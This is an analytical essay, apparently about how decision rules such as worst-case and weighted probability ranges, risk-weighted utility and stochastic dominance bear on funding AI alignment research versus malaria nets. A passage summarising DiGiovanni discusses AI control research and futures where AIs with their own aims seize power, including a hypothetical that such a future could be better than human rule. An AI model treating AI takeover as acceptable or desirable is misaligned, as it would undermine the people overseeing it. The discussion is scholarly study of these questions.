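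Buchak then supposes that nobody knows exactly how far either gamble shifts the odds. If the shift could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, someone with an α of a quarter values the insurance at 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.75 units. The lottery is also worth 0.75, because this rule treats ambiguity about good and bad events alike. The steady programme is still worth 1, so this person prefers it to both. Of the attitudes Buchak considers, only ambiguity aversion can produce this preference, since aversion to risk with known odds favours the insurance.

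This gives the critics of long shots only limited support. Buchak's ranking assumes that the programmes are equally good on average, and she notes that otherwise it shows only whether ambiguity raises or lowers each option's value. The discount is also limited. If the range contains no harm, someone with an α of a quarter values a gamble at no less than half of what it is worth at the middle of its range. For the illustrative grant, the middle is about 40 million lives, 7,000 times what the safe bet saves, so ordinary ambiguity aversion hardly matters.

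### When the range includes harm

The best case must get much more weight if the research might backfire. Suppose the funder's range for the net effect runs from a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe to a 1-in-100 chance of averting one. The worst case is then an expected loss of 8 million lives, and the best case needs about a tenth of the weight, rather than 1 part in 16,000, for the grant to come out ahead. In general, someone with an α of a quarter will accept a grant like this only if the best-case expected benefit is more than three times the worst-case expected harm.

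The table shows the results for three illustrative ranges. The larger payoff, 10^17 lives, is the billion-year future on Earth.

| Range for the net effect | Lives at stake | Worst-case rule | Weight on the best case at which the grant wins | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 | 8 billion | Safe bet | Over 1 in 16,000 | No ranking |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 | 10^17 | Grant | Any | Grant |
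| Zero to 1 in 100 | 8 billion | Safe bet | Over 1 in 14,000 | No ranking |
| Zero to 1 in 100 | 10^17 | Safe bet | Over 1 in 175 billion | No ranking |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of harm to 1 in 100 | 8 billion | Safe bet | Over 1 in 11 | No ranking |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of harm to 1 in 100 | 10^17 | Safe bet | Over 1 in 11 | No ranking |

Raising the stakes doesn't help in the last two rows, because it multiplies the harm along with the benefit. The same is true of any grant that might do more harm than good, so the unanimity rule gives a funder no guidance on a very wide range of grants.

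DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this class includes practically everything people do to benefit the whole world's long-run future. People can't conceive of many of the possibilities that matter, and can only describe the rest coarsely. The possibilities they do think of are a biased sample, shaped by their interests, their reading and their wish to act. They also can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because each newly discovered consideration should change their view of those still undiscovered, though it is unclear in which direction.

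DiGiovanni gives an example about AI control, which is research on preventing an AI from doing damage even if it has bad goals. The example considers four kinds of future: AIs with their own aims take over, relatively benevolent people lock in their values, relatively malevolent people do so, or something else happens. The research might lower the chance of an AI takeover by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1 point, perhaps by making companies complacent.

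In one pair of calculations, the research lowers the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of the benevolent future by 1, and the AI future is worth 0.7 units. If the benevolent future is worth 2 units, the research does 0.0058 units of good, but if it is worth only 0.2, the research does 0.0122 units of harm. DiGiovanni admits the figures were pulled "out of thin air" and says the point is that nobody has good reason to narrow the range.

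The second calculation assumes that a future run by AIs that seized power could be more than three times as good as one run by benevolent people. A funder who counts only people alive today can set that possibility aside if a takeover would kill them all. But the unanimity rule still gives this funder no answer, because DiGiovanni's range for the research's effect on the chance of a takeover includes an increase. Under the weighted rule, the research is worth doing if the best case gets more than about a third of the weight.

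Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill disagree with DiGiovanni about how wide a reasonable range is. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that it could include the view that work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this badly underestimates the potential for such work to backfire. Even a range that started at their figure wouldn't settle the illustrative choice, because that figure amounts to 200 lives for $20 million. They offered it only as an example of an overly pessimistic view, so their own lower limit may be well above it.

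*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply on the EA Forum, objects that a question can be very difficult without being beyond all reasonable judgment. It says that claiming nobody could form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated, is extremely sceptical. Another critic points out that people also face unknown possibilities in everyday decisions and still choose. DiGiovanni answers that people understand everyday situations far better and have a record of handling them well, whereas people trying to improve the whole future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

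The argument doesn't favour the safe bet either, since it also stops a funder from ranking malaria nets above doing nothing. DiGiovanni says other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide action. A funder might buy the nets out of compassion for children at risk now, but that decision wouldn't rest on a comparison of total consequences.

### Two refusals that add up to a loss

Elga's case against probability ranges uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. One loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Yet someone whose credence in rain runs from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet under the unanimity rule, and must refuse each under the worst-case rule.

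A funder could make the same mistake with grants. Suppose, for illustration, that AI might progress slowly or quickly, and that the funder's credence in slow progress runs from 10% to 80%. Agenda A would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 in 1,000 if progress is slow and raise it by 2 in 1,000 if it is fast. Agenda B would raise the risk by 2 in 1,000 if progress is slow and cut it by 3 in 1,000 if it is fast. Funding both cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 either way, which saves 8 million lives in expectation. But a funder who judges each agenda separately, using the credence least favorable to it, rejects both. At those credences, A raises the expected risk by 1.5 in 1,000 and B raises it by 1 in 1,000.

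Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. He considers a rule that anyone who refuses the first bet must accept the second, but objects that the second bet's consequences are the same whether or not the person refused the first. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets.

The funder can avoid the loss by evaluating its budget as a whole, as it should under probability discounting. Buchak shows that combining two gambles reduces ambiguity only if their probabilities constrain each other, for example, if the circumstances that worsen one gamble's odds improve the other's. Thirty agendas that share one doubtful assumption all have their worst odds in the same circumstances, so funding them together is no less ambiguous than funding one.

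### Paying not to know

Judging by the worst case can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose one of two agendas, A and B, rests on a true assumption and the other on a false one, and the funder's credence that A is the right one ranges from 10% to 90%. A $20 million grant to the right agenda would save 20,000 lives in expectation, and the same grant to the other would save none. If the funder chooses by flipping a fair coin, it has exactly a 50% chance of backing the right agenda, whichever one that is. The coin flip would therefore save 10,000 lives in expectation, so the funder prefers it to the safe bet.

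Now suppose someone offers to reveal the result of the coin toss before the funder gives out the money. Whichever agenda the coin chose, the chance that the agenda is right becomes 10% to 90%. The worst case is now 2,000 lives saved, so the funder would switch to the safe bet, which saves 5,700. Knowing this in advance, the funder should give up as much as 4,300 lives' worth of good to keep the result hidden, although a coin toss is no evidence about either agenda. Philosophers call this widening of a probability range after learning something "dilation".

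The weighted rule avoids the problem in this example if the best case gets more than about 23% of the weight. Expected-value maximisers never give anything up to avoid free information in a choice like this one, which is a serious advantage of having a single probability, even a poorly supported one.

### Who sets the range

Someone who finds 1 in 1,000 too precise to believe can ask why 1 in 10 million is any better as the low end of a range. Defenders of ranges can reply that the ends are vague too, which does no harm as long as the decision doesn't depend on exactly where they lie. The decision on the illustrative grant does depend on this, because the low end is only about seven times below the break-even probability of 1 in 1.4 million.

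Each rule also gives control to a different adviser. Under the worst-case rule, the most pessimistic adviser decides. If that adviser's estimate rose from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, the grant's value would rise to 8,000 lives and it would beat the safe bet. No change in the optimists' views could have the same effect. Under the weighted rule, the most optimistic adviser usually matters more than the most pessimistic one. With 1% of the weight on the best case, lowering the top of the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the grant's value from about 800,000 lives to about 1,600, and the safe bet wins. Under the unanimity rule, a single dissenter can block any preference.

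Elga considers using the midpoint of the range as a compromise, but objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. The midpoint gives a ticket that pays $100 if the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste a value of exactly $45, which is as precise as the credence the range was supposed to replace. For the illustrative grant, the midpoint is about 1 in 200, five times the original estimate, so the funder would become more optimistic by admitting how little it knows.

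A funder can still ask each adviser to justify their end of the range. If the funder has good evidence that the total risk from AI is at least 5%, rather than the 0.1% Kosonen assumed, the low end rises fiftyfold to 1 in 200,000, and all three rules favor the grant. That evidence wouldn't help with a range that includes net harm, because a higher total risk gives the research more to prevent without making it less likely to backfire.

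## What risk-averse decision rules say

A funder who settles on a single probability for each step can still reject expected value out of risk aversion, which can take two forms. Some funders want above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, so they see alignment research as a kind of insurance. Others mainly want to avoid spending $20 million and achieving nothing, and the same research puts them off because it will probably fail. Two funders could therefore agree on every probability and still choose opposite options.

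### Aversion to bad outcomes

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species. At the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, depending on whether the birds have already migrated. She gets the same pleasure from every new species, so the second reserve is better in expectation, by 50 to 49. Choosing the first still seems perfectly reasonable, and diminishing pleasure can't explain that choice.

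Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that Buchak developed, permits choices like Sheila's. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement in turn:

risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + ...

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ the value of the next worst, and so on. P₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as the second, and P₃ the chance of one at least as good as the third. The risk function r turns each of these chances into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 1/2 chance gets a weight of 1/4, and one with a 1/10 chance gets a weight of 1/100.

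In one of Buchak's examples, a trip to the beach is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The chance of getting at least 3 is 0.8 and the chance of getting 6 is 0.4, so the expected value is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, or 4. Squaring those two chances lowers the value to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3, or 3.12. The same squaring lowers the value of Sheila's gamble from 50 species to 25.

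Squaring is moderately cautious. It gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) reports that Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at a little over five times as much weight.

In the simplest model of the alignment problem, either a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive today or they all survive. If the chance of survival is 80%, the risk-weighted value is 0.8² × 8 billion lives. The illustrative grant raises the chance to 80.1%, which raises its square from 0.64 to about 0.6416. The gain is about 12.8 million lives, 1.6 times the expected-value gain of 8 million. If the chance of survival is only 30%, the same grant raises the square from 0.09 to about 0.0906, and the gain is about 4.8 million lives, 0.6 times the expected-value gain.

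Under this rule, a small rise in the chance of survival counts for 2p times its expected value, where p is the chance of survival without it. The multiplier is 1 when survival and catastrophe are equally likely. It is higher when survival is more likely, because the rule gives extra weight to unlikely bad outcomes, and lower when survival is less likely, because the rule gives less weight to unlikely good ones.

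Some research would pay off only in the worst alignment worlds, where the problem is so hard that existing methods fail. A cautious funder who follows this rule should favour such research only if most worlds turn out well. If catastrophe is the likelier outcome, the rule discounts the research, even though the danger is greater. The rule also gives no bonus for hard worlds as such. It depends only on the final outcome, so research that averts a catastrophe in an easy world gets the same credit.

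The multiplier can change the verdict on the pessimistic version of the grant, which has a 1-in-a-million chance of making the difference. That version is worth 12,800 lives if the chance of survival is 80% and 4,800 if it is 30%, while the safe bet saves 5,700. The illustrative grant scores about 170,000 lives even at a 1% chance of survival, so the multiplier doesn't change the verdict on it.

The comparison assumes that the safe bet's benefit is secure whether or not a catastrophe follows. If the children the safe bet saves would die in the catastrophe too, the benefit exists only where everyone survives, and the rule discounts it as well. At a 30% chance of survival, the safe bet is then worth 0.09 × 5,700, or about 510 lives, and even the pessimistic grant is worth much more. Buchak models a sure benefit in roughly this way, as adding nothing if the worst happens. That is why risk-averse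 people rank the existential insurance first among her three equally good programmes, the steady programme second and the existential lottery last.

### Playing to your outs

Some of the most pessimistic people in alignment reason the other way. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing position into a winning one. A player who is behind should play as if the out is coming, because they will lose anyway if it isn't. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity will probably not survive may put everything into the few plans that could still work.

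If funders cared only about survival, as the card player cares only about winning, a risk-averse funder and a risk-neutral one would both choose the agenda that raised the odds most, because p² rises whenever p does. They disagree only when the money could also buy something else. When the chance of survival is 1%, a small rise in that chance counts under the squared rule for a fiftieth of its expected value, so a pessimist who follows the rule has a stronger reason than an optimist to buy malaria nets instead.

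Yudkowsky has proposed a scale that favors long shots instead, the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is worth as much as moving from 50% to 67%. Under the squared rule, the second move is worth more than 600 times as much as the first. The logarithmic scale may be good for keeping up morale or comparing people's contributions, but it is hard to defend as a measure of lives. The first move saves 80 million people in expectation, and the second saves more than a billion.

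Playing to an out also requires knowing that the winning card is in the deck. A player can check by counting cards, but an alignment researcher who assumes that AI will arrive slowly because their plan needs it to may be relying on a possibility that doesn't exist.

### Futures worse than extinction

In the two-outcome model, extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew points out that some futures may be worse, and that a risk-averse person who cares about the whole future should then worry more about those. He assigns made-up but deliberately modest probabilities to four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

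| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | About 2% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

A donor can cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which shifts that probability to the other three futures in proportion to how likely they already are. By expected value, this is an excellent use of money, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one and the donation adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years.

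Squaring the probabilities reverses the result. The weight on the happy future shrinks to 1 in 10 billion, while the weight on the miserable future doubles. Misery then outweighs happiness by 2,000 to 1, so an action that makes both slightly more likely counts as harmful. The rule even favours a charity that would bring humanity to a peaceful end. Pettigrew shows that any power of p above 1.5 gives this result. A power of 1.5 is not extremely cautious, since someone using it would give up a 50% chance of 100 new bird species for a guaranteed 36.

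Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction, and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory used in the calculation. The result also depends on the probability of misery. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, at 1 in 100 million, the squared rule would be almost indifferent. If it were any less likely than that, preventing extinction would rank higher, because the near-certain mediocre future would then determine the result.

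Pettigrew thinks the argument applies even to risk-neutral donors. In Pettigrew's example, eight hikers are roped together on a mountain, and their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. The leader knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the most cautious. Decisions about humanity's survival affect a great many people, some of them very cautious, so on this view everyone should make those decisions cautiously.

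Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a more natural explanation of why many people think the leader should turn back. Common-sense morality forbids exposing others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They don't claim that this duty exists, only that it explains popular intuitions better than special deference to the cautious does. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation that will probably help a consenting patient, without finding out how cautious the patient is about risk in general. This is hard to reconcile with Pettigrew's principle.

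They also doubt that anyone can defer to the attitudes of people who don't exist yet. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child in her thirties, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

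Mogensen finds a related problem in decisions for groups. Two cautious people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin flip can give one of them 11 and the other 0. With squared probabilities, each person values the flip at a quarter of 11, or 2.75, so both prefer the certain 5. But total welfare is 11 however the coin lands, and only 10 without the flip. Respecting each person's attitude therefore means choosing less total welfare, which someone who judges only by the total can't accept. Applying a single cautious attitude to the total avoids this, but goes against what both people want. Mogensen concludes that respect for others gives no reason to be risk-averse on behalf of future generations.

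These replies weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious, but they don't address donors who are cautious anyway. For those donors, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer the more practical answer that the best way to avoid a miserable future is to work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. At any level of risk aversion, shifting probability from a miserable future to a happy or mediocre one is better than shifting the same amount from a miserable future to extinction. The realistic routes to extinction, such as war or reckless development of AI, would also make a miserable future more likely.

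Alignment research can raise or lower this risk. Pettigrew's miserable future might be one in which a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else, and AI that reliably obeys its users could help an oligarchy as easily as a democracy. A risk-averse funder who counts future people should therefore care more than others do about who will control an aligned system, and has a reason to prefer agendas that make misuse harder.

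Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found another oddity in the rule. Suppose every planet with a civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100, and that all of them go the same way. With squared probabilities the gamble is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would end itself. It could do so now, or wait to see whether it can reach a second inhabited planet and prevent the same gamble there. Waiting does no harm and has a 50% chance of giving it that ability. Yet the rule scores ending now at −2, because the second planet still faces the gamble, and waiting at −15.5, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. This makes the rule awkward for funders, who pay for research in stages to keep their options open.

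### Aversion to achieving nothing

Difference-making risk aversion applies the same kind of caution to the funder's own effect. The worst outcome is now that the grant changes nothing, and the funder asks how likely it is to do better than that. With squared probabilities, the illustrative grant scores 0.001² × 8 billion, or 8,000 lives. It narrowly beats the safe bet, which still scores 5,700 because its effect is nearly certain. If the grant's chance of making the difference fell below about 1 in 1,200, the safe bet would win.

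The table shows how each estimate of what $20 million can do fares as caution increases. The scores are in lives.

| Estimate | Chance of making the difference | Expected value | Power of 1.5 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative grant | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 253,000 | 8,000 |
| Lifland | 1 in 150,000 | 53,000 | 140 | 0.4 |
| Todd | 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 | 23 | 0.03 |
| Pessimistic grant | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 8 | 0.008 |
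| Safe bet | Nearly certain | 5,700 | 5,700 | 5,700 |

A power of 1.5 rules out every estimate except the illustrative one. Lifland's figure fails at a power of about 1.2, and Todd's at about 1.08. The illustrative grant fails at about 2.05, so a funder with a power of about 2.6, the limit of what Buchak calls reasonable, would turn it down. For funders with this attitude, the first kind of caution is no help, because they don't want to buy insurance that will probably never pay out.

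Pooling money doesn't change the result either. At Todd's rate, $100 billion would buy a 1% chance of preventing extinction, or 80 million lives saved in expectation. That chance has a squared score of only 800,000, while the same money spent on the safe bet would save more than 28 million lives.

Rethink Priorities modelled both attitudes in 2023 for several kinds of charitable project. It included a chance that work on existential risk would backfire, and counted between 10,000 and 100,000 years of benefit for a long-term project. The table gives rounded scores per $1,000 under moderate risk aversion. Units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

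| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to achieving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, long-term, cautious version | 40,000 | 8,000 | −6,000 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,300 | 1,300 | 600 |
| Existential risk, near-term, cautious version | 600 | 80 | −60 |
| Malaria nets | 20 | 20 | 16 |

A donor averse to bad outcomes should still rate the long-term project 400 times as highly as the nets, but one averse to achieving nothing should rate it worse than doing nothing. The second donor's rule magnifies the chance of backfiring and shrinks the much larger but unlikely benefit. Both the nets and the hen campaigns do well under either attitude. The figures depend on the modellers' guesses about how long a rescued future would last and how often projects backfire, but changing those guesses wouldn't make the two attitudes lead to the same conclusion.

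### What counts as making a difference

The score also depends on what the funder counts as an achievement. When Rethink Priorities tried treating a lower probability of catastrophe as valuable in itself, the cautious long-term project scored about 25,000, even under the stronger of two levels of aversion to uncertainty about its effect.

The table below shows how much this choice matters for the illustrative grant. In every row, the grant's expected value is 8 million lives, and the squared rule applies to the chance of reaching the stated milestone.

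| What the funder counts as its achievement | Chance | Expected lives saved if it happens | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the risk by 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 8 million | 8 million |
| Technical success | 5% | 160 million | 400,000 |
| Developers using the result in time | 1% | 800 million | 80,000 |
| Averting a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 |

The grant has the same effect on the world in every row. A funder who wants to have backed a useful technique can comfortably fund the agenda, while one who wants to have saved the world will hesitate. It is hard to see why this difference in funders' aims should matter to the people whose lives are at stake.

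Greaves and three co-authors argue that the desire to make a difference conflicts with benevolence. A benevolent person wants the world to go well, but someone who is risk-averse about their own contribution can choose an option that is worse for the world.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether an existing programme saves 100 people on heads or nobody on tails. A donor can add 10 lives either way, so the world gets an even chance of 110 or 10. Or the donor can replace the programme with one that saves 11 people on heads and 111 on tails, so the world gets an even chance of 111 or 11. The second option is better for the world. But the donor's own effect would be 89 fewer lives on heads and 111 more on tails, which scores −39 with squared probabilities, so a donor averse to failure picks the first option.

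The donor has violated stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Almost every decision theory rules out choosing a dominated option, because doing so lowers the chance of reaching some level of value without raising the chance of reaching any other.

The co-authors also show that a group of people with this attitude can defeat its own purpose. Suppose each of 10,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. Each scores the gamble at 0.0001 × 200, or 0.02 lives, and takes the sure thing, so together they save 10,000 people. If they had all gambled, they would have saved about 20,000 on average, and almost certainly many more than 10,000.

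Alignment donors' bets all concern the same catastrophe, so they don't average out, and even a large group of donors could achieve nothing. The second objection is therefore weaker for them than for, say, funders of medical research, but the first applies in full.

Wanting one's own money to matter can be rational in some senses. Buchak notes that some donors may care specifically about the good their own money does, in which case they treat the rest of the world as fixed. A foundation may also have to show its trustees results or keep up its staff's morale. These are reasons to include some safer grants in a portfolio, but poor reasons to tell the public that those grants do more good.

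### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Someone averse to bad outcomes has to account for uncertainty about the rest of the world, which limits how cautious they can be. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposed replacing expected value with stochastic dominance. The requirement to avoid dominated options is very weak by itself. Neither a certainty of saving one life nor a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 8 billion dominates the other. But Tarsney showed that dominance settles many more choices once people allow for background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how much good and bad there is in the world that they can't affect.

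Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is enormous. Nobody knows to within several billion how many people have ever lived, or whether their lives were good on balance. Far more animals have lived, and estimates of even their present populations vary by several orders of magnitude. Tarsney estimates that if an average vertebrate matters at least a ten-thousandth as much as a person, the interquartile range of plausible totals (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) is at least about 100 trillion human lives.

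The background has a 50% chance of reaching the median total. Half the probability lies within a range of 100 trillion lives, so one extra life raises the chance of reaching the median by roughly 0.5 ÷ 100 trillion. Suppose a long shot has probability p of succeeding, and success would lift almost any total above the median. It helps whenever the background alone would have fallen short, which happens half the time, so it raises the chance by 0.5 × p. The long shot does better than one extra life if p is more than 1 in 100 trillion.

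A similar comparison has to hold at every other level of value. It does so if the background has heavy tails, meaning that extremely good and bad totals aren't too unlikely. With a thin-tailed bell curve, the sure life would do more at the very lowest levels and the long shot wouldn't dominate. Under suitable assumptions, Tarsney's rule of thumb for astronomically large payoffs is:

threshold probability ≈ sure payoff ÷ spread of the background

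Above the threshold, the long shot is better under any rule that respects stochastic dominance, including rules that cap utility, rules that discount the best and worst cases, and risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak accepts that even a risk-averse person should then choose the option with the higher expected value.

Tarsney applies the formula to someone with $3,500, enough to save one life through public health work, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 100 trillion. A deliberately cautious estimate for the long shot assumes a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, with a tenth of that risk coming from biotechnology, and assumes that $250 billion would reduce the biotechnology risk by a hundredth. At that rate, $3,500 buys about a 1 in 7 trillion chance of preventing extinction.

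Preventing extinction doesn't guarantee a vast future. Tarsney gives humanity a 1-in-100 chance of going on to realise most of its potential, which lowers the figure to about 1 in 700 trillion, below the threshold. Todd's more optimistic estimate gives about 1 in 290 billion, well above it. Someone who gives Todd's estimate even 1% credence gets at least 1 in 29 trillion, which is still enough. Tarsney concludes that the long shot very probably dominates, but accepts that reasonable people could disagree.

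The same reasoning applies to a $20 million grant. The sure payoff is 5,700 lives, so the threshold is about 1 in 18 billion. Even in the pessimistic version of the grant, the chance of success is well above that after the same 1-in-100 reduction. A 1-in-a-trillion chance falls below the threshold, so a cautious funder may turn down a grant with those odds. Dividing a programme into smaller grants makes no difference, because each has a smaller sure payoff and the threshold falls in proportion.

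For a funder who counts only people alive today, the payoff is 8 billion lives. That is so small beside a background spread of 100 trillion that dominance closely follows expected value. The illustrative grant's 8 million expected lives therefore beat the safe bet's 5,700. But at Kosonen's estimate of 1 in 5 million, the safe bet has the higher expected value, and the background gives no reason to reject it.

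### Where the result stops

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of the spread, and most of that estimate comes from animals. If a funder left animals out and put the spread at 10 billion lives, the threshold for a $20 million grant with an astronomical payoff would rise to about 1 in 1.8 million, and the pessimistic grant would no longer meet it. Learning more about the past would also narrow the spread and raise the threshold. A discovery about prehistoric fish could therefore release a funder from a duty to pay for alignment research. This is strange, and people who objected to letting such questions depend on facts about ancient Egypt will object to it too.

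The argument also assumes that the background is independent of what the long shot achieves. Much of the uncertainty about past animals is about which minds matter and how much, and that also affects the value of the future. If someone's uncertainties about the past and the future are correlated, the relevant spread in the formula may be much smaller than 100 trillion.

Background uncertainty doesn't defeat Pettigrew's argument either. A billion years of misery would outweigh even a background spread of 100 trillion lives. A donation that makes such a future slightly more likely raises the chance of the lowest totals, so it can't dominate doing nothing. The same is true of any alignment grant with a serious chance of causing a disaster on that scale.

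Tarsney proved that for any given amount of background uncertainty, some probabilities are too small for a long shot to stochastically dominate a safer option, however large the payoff. His example is a person with a tiny chance of carrying a new and deadly germ without symptoms. If the future could hold 10^52 lives, maximizing expected value might require that person to give up restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day. Stochastic dominance doesn't require this, because the chance of preventing extinction is so small compared with the burden of the precautions.

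The result does not apply to difference-making risk aversion, because a funder who looks only at its own effect ignores the background. Such a funder can keep refusing every grant below 1 in 1,200, but it must accept that some of those grants would have given the world better odds at every level of value.
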